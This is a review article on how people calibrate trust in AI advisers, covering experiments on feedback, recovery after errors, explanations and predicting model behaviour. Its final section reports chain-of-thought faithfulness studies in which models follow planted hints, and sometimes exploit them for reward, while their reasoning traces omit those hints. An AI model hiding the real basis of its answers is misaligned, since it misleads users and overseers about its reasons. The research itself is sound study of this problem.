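| Unsure (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right (106 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and right (97 people) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, four answers were enough for people to learn a good deal about the adviser. But when they were unsure of their own answer, 61% still went along with an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be chance.)

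The last two rows come from a single experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so differences between the groups of students can't explain the result. The experiment also included people who saw only a line stating which answer was correct, without reasons or a chance to reply. With feedback, 25% of them followed a hint from an adviser with a perfect record, and 6% followed a hint from an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So reasons made the adviser far more convincing, but with or without them, people needed feedback to learn from its record.

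### Doubting the answer without doubting the adviser

People who received no feedback noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions, when the adviser explained an answer that differed from theirs, 81% of people switched to its answer if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With bare hints, right answers had no such advantage (25% and 32%). This difference fits the view that reasons give people something to check.

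The simple formula predicts that people who resisted so many wrong answers would trust the adviser less by the fifth question, but they didn't. The formula assumes that people lose some trust in the adviser each time they doubt an answer, which seems too optimistic. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

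People's opinions of the advisers did shift a little. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, they rated the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0 on a seven-point scale of how often the adviser said incorrect things. They gave these ratings after the fifth question, on which they had followed both advisers about equally often. From the ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that people were learning to be careful.

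Jones and colleagues also conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of people at the first disagreement, before it had any record. It persuaded 90% after four right answers, not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed record. But the adviser argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same share of true claims, the share of people persuaded rose from 74% with no record to 90% after a perfect one. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the increase was only just significant, but it suggests that people can gain some trust too.

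Human advisers persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, which was not a significant difference. The advisers often explained right answers badly. One told a participant that helium "makes it defy gravity". People may not trust an adviser much more after learning that an answer was right if the explanation was poor.

These experiments tested people under unusually difficult conditions. Unlike ordinary chatbots, the adviser was instructed to defend wrong answers, and participants earned nothing for being accurate. But participants also had reason to doubt the adviser, because they had agreed to take part in a study involving some deception and the instructions warned them that it might not always be correct.

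### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Without feedback, people can still compare a model's answers with what they already know. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three experiments on this with machine-learning models that were not chatbots. People's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on the tasks they felt confident about. Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) had reported a similar pattern in research on advice. As Jones and colleagues describe it, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as the shared answers are right.

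We can work out when agreement is a good guide. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person gets it right with probability h, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. Then

share of answers on which they agree = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

This is the earlier formula with d = h and f = 1 − h. If she is right 95% of the time when she feels confident, she will agree with 77% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and with half the answers from one that is right half the time. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with half the answers regardless of the model's accuracy.

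On the questions that Jones and colleagues used, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. A perfect adviser would therefore agree with 55% of these confident answers, and one that was always wrong would agree with 45%. Nobody could tell the two apart from four conversations. The researchers also made the adviser agree with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, so agreement carried no information. People may learn more in everyday use, when they ask about things they know well.

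What people learn about a chatbot's reliability on one subject may not apply to others. A history teacher who finds a chatbot reliable on the French Revolution has learned little about the quality of its tax advice, which she is more likely to need. People who judge a chatbot by whether it agrees with them will also favour one that picks up on their beliefs and repeats them.

The format of the answers matters too. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the dates of historical events and did learn, without feedback, which advisers were good. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 reveals his ignorance to anyone with a rough idea of the period. A wrong choice between two options reveals much less about the adviser, and a fluent argument can make it sound reasonable.

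### Explanations in a repeated legal task

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases using numerical advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was high for some participants and low for others, and its explanations were either human-like or more abstract. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI significantly more, and their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases.

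Human-like explanations raised trust only when the AI was accurate. If such explanations simply persuaded people, they should have raised trust in the inaccurate AI too. Perhaps a friendly explanation sounds sensible when the sentence is plausible but can't make an absurd one convincing. That would be encouraging, but the result may depend on how bad the advice is, and the most harmful errors are ones people can't spot at a glance.

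Kahr et al. later reported that a replication gave comparable results. They also found that people's trust in earlier cases predicted both their trust and their reliance in later ones. This may be because first impressions last, or because some people are more trusting than others throughout.

### Trust after an error

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, studied what happens when a mostly accurate language model makes an early mistake. They showed 68 people its answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Each participant got one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give the system feedback and have some control over it.

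Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. There was no detectable difference in recovery between the three remedies, but with about 23 people per remedy, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Everyone received a remedy, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than nothing.

The Beta model also predicts that recovery slows down, since each right answer adds less than the one before. But a person with the Beta(4, 1) prior would be back at 80% after only two more right answers, and Martell and colleagues' participants took longer. Their trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were, and some said they still distrusted it after a long run of right answers. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently,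 but 20 trivia answers are too few to show this.

Recovery was faster in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), in which 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The advice contained an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell after errors at either point and soon recovered, but reliance fell only after early errors. As in the Beta model, people who had already seen good advice reacted less to a mistake.

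A third experiment seems to show the opposite. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either as possible security threats for the military or as possibly harmful to children on social media. Most participants saw one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in between. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

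Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came at the end, compared with 3.35 when the final error was minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error, but there were no significant differences in the social media setting.

The timing of the researchers' questions helps reconcile the two results. Kahr and colleagues could follow trust as it fell and recovered. Freel and colleagues asked only at the end. By then, people who had seen an early error had watched the AI classify 13 more images correctly, while people who had seen a late error had watched no correct classifications after it. In the Beta model, both groups would finish with the same estimate. They didn't, which suggests that people give extra weight to what they saw last, at least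 when it was a serious error. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = .08) when Freel and colleagues left out the participants who saw no error.

People can reasonably give a severe error more weight than a trivial one. Both are equal evidence of how often the AI is wrong, but the severe error is better evidence of how much harm a mistake could do. A five-point trust rating combines frequency and harm in a single number.

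Pareek et al. (2024) point out that better accuracy can restore trust in this way only if users can detect the improvement, and that they may not be able to when they know much less than the system. Most people can recognise a run of right answers to easy trivia questions, but a patient reading about drug interactions may be unable to tell whether the last ten answers were any better than the one that turned out to be wrong.

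To learn how reliable a system is, people also have to keep using it. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, had 360 people classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For each one, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to an AI classifier without seeing its prediction. The AI was right about 16 of the 20. Participants learned straight away whether each decision was correct, but when they decided for themselves, they didn't find out what the AI would have chosen. So people who never handed over a decision learned nothing new about the AI. Similarly, someone who gives up on a chatbot after one bad answer won't see the good answers that might have changed her mind. Someone who trusts it too much will at least see more of its mistakes, though she may not recognise them.

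### Showing people the limits in advance

If people are slow to learn about a system's weaknesses, designers could show people those weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of the skin. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five introductions.

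| Group | Examples in the introduction |
|---|---|
| Low information | None |
| Positive examples | Two predictions about which the AI was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions about which the AI was unconfident |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction |

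Everyone then judged 15 predictions. Each came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the AI was likely to be on that photograph, and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. They did not learn whether the predictions were right.

Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference. This is not very surprising, because the negative examples showed the AI being unsure rather than wrong. For trust in individual predictions, the only reliable difference was between the limitations group and the group that saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and the calibration of these two groups' trust differed on only three. On a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the differences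 disappeared once the researchers controlled for background factors, including how inclined people already were to trust AI.

Trust fell slightly over the 15 predictions, but the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included the five introductions. The researchers found no sign that people became better calibrated with practice. They could not reliably estimate how calibration changed from one prediction to the next, so they may have missed some improvement. However, people received no feedback on correctness, so there was little reason to expect them to improve.

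Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The study used five sets of 15 predictions, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. Which set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3%.

Much of that difference may come from how calibration was calculated. The researchers measured it as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, mostly its performance on the set that the person saw. Suppose everyone gave a trust rating of 70 without looking at the predictions. People whose set was 70% accurate would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set was 50% accurate would be off by 20 points. The set would explain all of the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from it. In the trust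 ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%, so both had small effects of about the same size.

### Weeks and years of use

All the experiments with language models described here were short. Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations in one session, and Martell and colleagues' participants saw 20 answers. The longer studies involved other kinds of system.

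In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) followed 171 people for seven days in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each day, participants studied a text and took a quiz on it. A system called PLANT recommended which passages to study. Participants believed it ran on language-processing algorithms, but the researchers had written its recommendations themselves. On the fourth day, about half the participants received a bad recommendation.

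That day, people who received the bad recommendation rated their trust at 74 out of 100, compared with 87 for the others. Some participants could read a general description of how PLANT worked. This didn't significantly affect their trust on the first day (86 with the description and 85 without), or during the week if PLANT made no mistakes. Those who received the bad recommendation also got a notice that one of the algorithms had malfunctioned, with a button for more details. Their trust recovered more steeply than that of people who got no explanation. By the fifth day it was 85, compared with 80 for the group without explanations, but this gap could be due to chance, and Zafari and colleagues do not count it as support for their hypothesis. The notice also said that the problem was fixed, which may have reassured people more than the explanation did.

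Some participants said they wanted explanations to be available even if they never opened them. Similarly, Theta's links made it seem more credible to some people who didn't click them. Over a long period, unread explanations could give a model a reputation for openness that is a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

Zafari and colleagues had first piloted the study over seven weeks. Only 13 of the 75 participants finished, so the researchers cut the study to seven days and changed how they paid people. Anyone studying months of use faces the same dropout problem, and the people who stay to the end may well be those who trusted the system most.

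Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery planning task with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some first experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time afterwards. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. Kahr notes that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. An experienced user may forgive errors because she has learned that they are rare, or because she has got used to them.

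Everyday users do get some feedback by looking things up. Alongside their experiment, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and about 95% said they verified some of a chatbot's answers but not all. Only 14 people said they always verified them. If users mostly check answers that seem doubtful, they will learn how often doubtful answers are wrong, but not how often convincing ones are.

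## Whether people who feel they understand a model can predict it

Someone who can't check a model's answers might still know when to trust it if they understood how it produces them, because they could predict which questions it would get wrong. People who read a model's explanations often feel that they understand it better. Researchers test whether they do by asking them to predict what the model will do next.

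### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of much simpler things than language models. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then explained four of these step by step, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

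People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Chad notices as soon as she tries to name it, but she can use a zipper every day without noticing that she doesn't know what the slider does to the teeth.

Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated things. Failing to explain a zipper may therefore make a person more modest in general, so the drop in ratings may not come only from discovering particular gaps.

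### Testing people on an AI they thought they understood

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted this procedure to an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risks. The explanations were cells coloured red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points.

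Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict eight of its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
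| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised online participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI by about 0.4 points. Writing an account of the AI and taking the test hardly changed these ratings, but they fell by a full point once participants saw their results, ending lower than before any explanation. When a moderator was present, ratings already fell at the writing stage. These participants spent about eleven minutes on their accounts, compared with seven online, and may have noticed more of the gaps in their understanding.

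In six of the eight test questions, participants chose which of five ranges the AI's prediction would fall in. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed would get 1.9 right on average. Participants averaged 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 online, so they had learned a little about the AI.

Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved their predictions. The final ratings may also be a little too low. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the different facts. Someone could know that credit history matters most and still not be able to tell whether the predicted risk was 35% or 45%, which fell into different ranges.

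### A system that couldn't see colour

Even a reader who can't predict individual outputs might learn from explanations what a system is bad at. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with AI systems that answer questions about pictures. For half of the items, they secretly gave the system a greyscale copy of the picture that participants saw in colour. They chose greyscale items that the systems got wrong but would have got right in colour, so the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake.

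Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw explanations. After each item, they rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The table shows average ratings for the greyscale items, calculated from the published figures for each system.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
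|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating, even though all of these answers were wrong. Some of the increases may have been justified, because a greyscale picture still shows shapes quite well. The higher rating for colour was a mistake, since the system had no colours to recognise.

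The explanations hid the defect because the systems guessed the colours. When asked what season a picture showed, a system given the greyscale copy answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had presumably learned from its training data that trees are usually green. A participant looking at the colour picture would see green trees and reasonably conclude that the system could see their colour.

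"Illusion of competence" is a strong name for ratings that stayed below the middle of the scale with or without explanations. People could see that the answers were wrong. They rated colour 0.37 points below the other three abilities when they had explanations and 0.26 points below when they didn't, so the explanations may have helped them slightly to locate the problem. Participants also saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, so they couldn't watch one system repeat the same kind of mistake. A regular user of a single broken system might work out what was wrong with it.

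### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability offers a more direct test of what an explanation teaches. It works in three steps:

1. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation.
2. She predicts how the model will answer a changed question.
3. The researchers put the changed question to the model and compare its answer with her prediction.

The idea is older than chatbots, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to free-form explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people don't commonly eat pork in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation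 was coherent and factually correct, but it gave the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

Chen and colleagues call the share of correct predictions *precision*:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose a researcher writes ten changed questions, and the explanation about pork implies an answer to eight of them. If GPT-4 gives the implied answer to six of those eight, precision is 75%. The two questions with no implied answer don't count, because a reader couldn't use the explanation to predict GPT-4's answers to them. Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, or how varied the predictable questions are. An explanation about what people eat in Morocco covers more questions than one about a single café.

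The reader has to follow the model's reasoning even when it is absurd. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, she should predict that it will say pigs can use them. So a false explanation can have high precision. If a model says Los Angeles is west of Reno because Los Angeles is near the coast, the reader would expect it to say that San Diego is west of Reno too. If it does, she can check a map and discover a kind of question that the model gets wrong.

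Without the atlas, she could predict the answer about San Diego and still believe it. So predicting a model improves her trust only if she knows enough to recognise where its reasoning goes wrong.

### How precise the explanations were

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human being. Precision averaged about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4's explanations did somewhat better than GPT-3.5's. There was no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards, although one might expect reasoning that comes first to reveal more about how the model works.

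Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. Comparing four explanations of each question, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). The raters' plausibility scores correlated only moderately with each other, at about 0.38, but that is too high for disagreement among raters to account for the result. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models more predictable.

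The result suggests that readers can't tell whether an explanation is predictive by how sensible it sounds. They would presumably have rated the BLT explanation highly, for example. But four explanations of the same question may not differ much in quality, which would make any correlation harder to find.

The 80% figure is a better measure of the explanations than of ordinary readers. Chen and colleagues' annotators had passed a qualification test and were asked to work out what each explanation logically implied. They always had an explanation when they made predictions, so we can't tell how many they would have got right from the model's original answer alone.

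### Predictions before and after an explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. They then made another prediction with GPT-4's explanation in front of them. The researchers changed the questions in several ways, some of which made prediction much harder than others.

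| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant facts (e.g. that the animal is a wild tiger) | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term (e.g. "car" with "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a quantity (e.g. "all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Reversing an assumption (e.g. that France has a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Asking a related question written by a language model | 53% | 53% |
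| All changes | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, accuracy rose by two percentage points after people saw the explanations, or about 14 of 700 predictions, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If 1 means a coin flip and 5 means certainty, people were about 78% confident before the explanation and 92% confident after it, but they were right slightly more than 60% of the time both before and after.

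Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time. No group made two predictions without seeing an explanation, so we can't tell how much. Whatever the cause, participants became much more confident in their predictions even though the predictions had hardly improved.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions for both people and language models, but their evidence is much stronger for the language models. When they had two models make the same predictions as people, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. But the models first judged whether the answer was predictable at all, so they may have improved partly by attempting more predictions. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so an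 explanation that helps a language model predict another model may not help a human reader much.

The volunteers' written reasons help show when explanations were useful. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. This gave a participant a criterion, which she used to predict how GPT-4 would answer a new question about whether few American students are guaranteed lunch.

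Other explanations included details that seemed relevant but didn't determine the model's next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found that such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. Explanations also helped little when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned.

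### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond yes-or-no questions to news summaries and medical suggestions. Nobody can predict a summary word for word, so they split each explanation into separate points. For example, if the explanation was that a summary should include the key event and any important statistics, student annotators checked whether the model's summary of a new article contained both.

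GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of new articles contained 81 to 89% of the expected points, depending on when it wrote the explanation. Its medical suggestions contained only 51 to 59%. When the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to follow, it included every point, so the lower figures come from cases where it wasn't given the explanation and did something else.

The score for summaries is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had told the model to keep these explanations abstract, and one of their sample explanations was that a summary should start with the subject's key decision or action. Almost any summary of a news story does that, so a reader could have predicted it without an explanation. Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers did not compare these predictions with ones made from the original answer alone.

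Medical advice is harder to predict because an accurate explanation of one answer needn't mention every fact that would change the advice. A model might suggest a proper warm-up to someone who gets chest pain during exercise. If she adds that she has started taking a supplement full of caffeine, a sensible model would tell her to stop taking it, but an explanation of the first suggestion had no need to mention caffeine. The medical figures are also rough, because GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in splitting 13 of the 30 medical explanations into points. Limpijankit and colleagues consider the method less suitable for this task.

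### Which step led to which

People feel that they understand tidier texts better. Palod and colleagues found that participants rated rewritten versions of DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace more helpful than the original, although a trace might be expected to teach readers more than a short justification because the model writes it while working towards the answer.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning: R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations based on them, or traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts in a passage. People preferred the program's traces, rating them 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. R1's own traces averaged about 3.4 across the ratings of interpretability.

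The program's traces were orderly and correct, but they didn't record any language model's reasoning. People were probably rating how well they could follow the argument. People also gave these traces the highest score for letting them anticipate the next step, but Bhambri and colleagues never asked them to predict a step.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can follow how a real reasoning trace develops. They gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions about traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on easy maths problems. For each question, they highlighted one sentence in a trace, and people chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

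To establish the correct answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, left the others in place, and had the model write the highlighted sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, so any difference had to come from the deletion. Another language model then rated from 0 to 10 how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the score was 2 or lower, counted it as not an influence if the score was 8 or higher, and left out cases in between. They checked 200 of the sentences by hand and agreed with all the ratings.

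In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The highlighted sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts to write about what it should find first. Another option restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious choice.

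The example also shows why the test is hard. Deleting the sentence that restates the numbers changes nothing, because the model can still get them from the problem itself. Since the researchers deleted only one sentence at a time, information that appears twice will seem to have no influence. A remark with no mathematical content, however, can count as an influence because it changes what the model writes next.

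Some of the changes didn't matter much to the solution. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." When the researchers deleted the earlier sentence "Let me calculate 25% of 16", it began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" instead. These are two ways of doing the same calculation, so someone who wants to know whether the model's answer is right has little reason to care which one it writes.

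The researchers also left out the sentence just before the highlighted one, because a model that loses its last sentence will write it again. This removed many of the connections that readers would find easiest to spot. The questions were only about the wording of the next step, so people who failed them might still be able to predict the model's answer to a changed problem.

Still, people had a fair chance to do well. The instructions told them exactly what kind of influence to look for, and each question showed how the new sentence would begin. They spent almost a minute on each question and could earn a bonus, but none got even half the questions right. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. So a reading of the trace that seems obvious to most people is often wrong about how the model got from one sentence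 to the next.

People were right 38% of the time about R1's traces but only 21% of the time about Qwen3's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that Qwen3's traces led people to the wrong sentences. With about 25 questions per model, the gap may partly reflect which sentences the researchers happened to pick. Still, a gap this large makes it risky to apply the overall figure of 29% to other models.

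### When explanations do improve prediction

In some experiments, explanations have helped people predict an AI's behavior. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 studies of how people use explanations, most of which involved classifiers and recommendation systems. Explanations usually made people feel they understood the system better, but had mixed effects on how well they understood it when tested.

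One success they list is an experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In it, LIME, which estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, helped people predict a classifier's outputs for tables of data, but not for text. Many of the explanations tested made no clear difference. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, people who saw how important each piece of information was felt they understood the model better and also did better on tests of their understanding.

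Explanations may be more useful for predicting a model that works on tables, because every new case has the same columns. Someone who learns that a past default greatly raises one borrower's predicted risk can apply that to the next borrower, though the AI may combine the facts in ways she doesn't expect. Questions to a chatbot have no fixed columns, so what a reader learns from an explanation about BLTs applies to pork belly only if the model reasons about both in the same way, and GPT-4 reasoned about them differently.

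People can also learn more than they realise. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people the inner workings of an algorithm improved their predictions but did not significantly raise their sense of understanding. Perhaps the details also showed them how complicated the algorithm was. A designer who relied on users' ratings of their own understanding would have concluded that the explanation didn't help.

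People judge their understanding of a model more accurately when they find out how well they predict it. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, participants who had done worse on the prediction test lowered their ratings of their own understanding more after seeing their results. A chatbot user can run a similar test after reading an explanation by changing a detail of her question, writing down the answer she expects, and asking again.

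Someone testing whether she understands a model should give more weight to a wrong prediction than to a right one. Suppose a person who understands the model correctly predicts 90% of its yes/no answers, and a person who doesn't predicts 61%, the rate for Hong and Roth's volunteers before they saw any explanation. Each right prediction then multiplies the odds that she understands the model by 0.90 / 0.61, or about 1.5. Each wrong one multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.39, or about a quarter, so it takes three or four right predictions to offset one wrong one.

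## Whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

Suppose a recruiter asks a model which of two applicants to interview, and it picks Anna, saying she has more experience. The recruiter can check this in the two CVs, and if it's true, it is a reason to interview Anna however the model chose her. But suppose the model picked her because her CV came first in the file. A recruiter who thinks the model goes by experience will be wrong about how it will choose next time, and won't think to shuffle the CVs.

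A model's account of how it reached one answer is a reason to trust its next answer only if the account is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. Researchers can't look those reasons up, so they change something in the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

The usual test has three steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer.
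2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

If the model switches to B and its explanation discusses only chemistry, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer.

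Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks. These systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the biases.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a larger test, with six kinds of hint, on models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not a sign that the stated reasons are complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its traces still mentioned them less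 than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions at undergraduate to graduate level. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. On average, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged this, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

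| Source of the hinted answer | Answers that switched | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The software that grades the answers | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. People often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or what it said last week, but they seldom paste in a stolen answer key. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

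### How far to trust the rates

Young's figure for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap. R1 scored 94.8% when he judged the traces a second way, first searching for phrases such as "professor said" and then passing only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

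The two methods disagreed most on traces involving the professor's opinion. The phrase search and panel counted 97.3% of them as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor's opinion, work through the problem as if the opinion didn't matter, and still end with the professor's answer. That trace is faithful if mentioning an influence is enough, but not if the model must also say that the influence made a difference. A reader who wants to know how much of the answer came from the professor needs the stricter standard.

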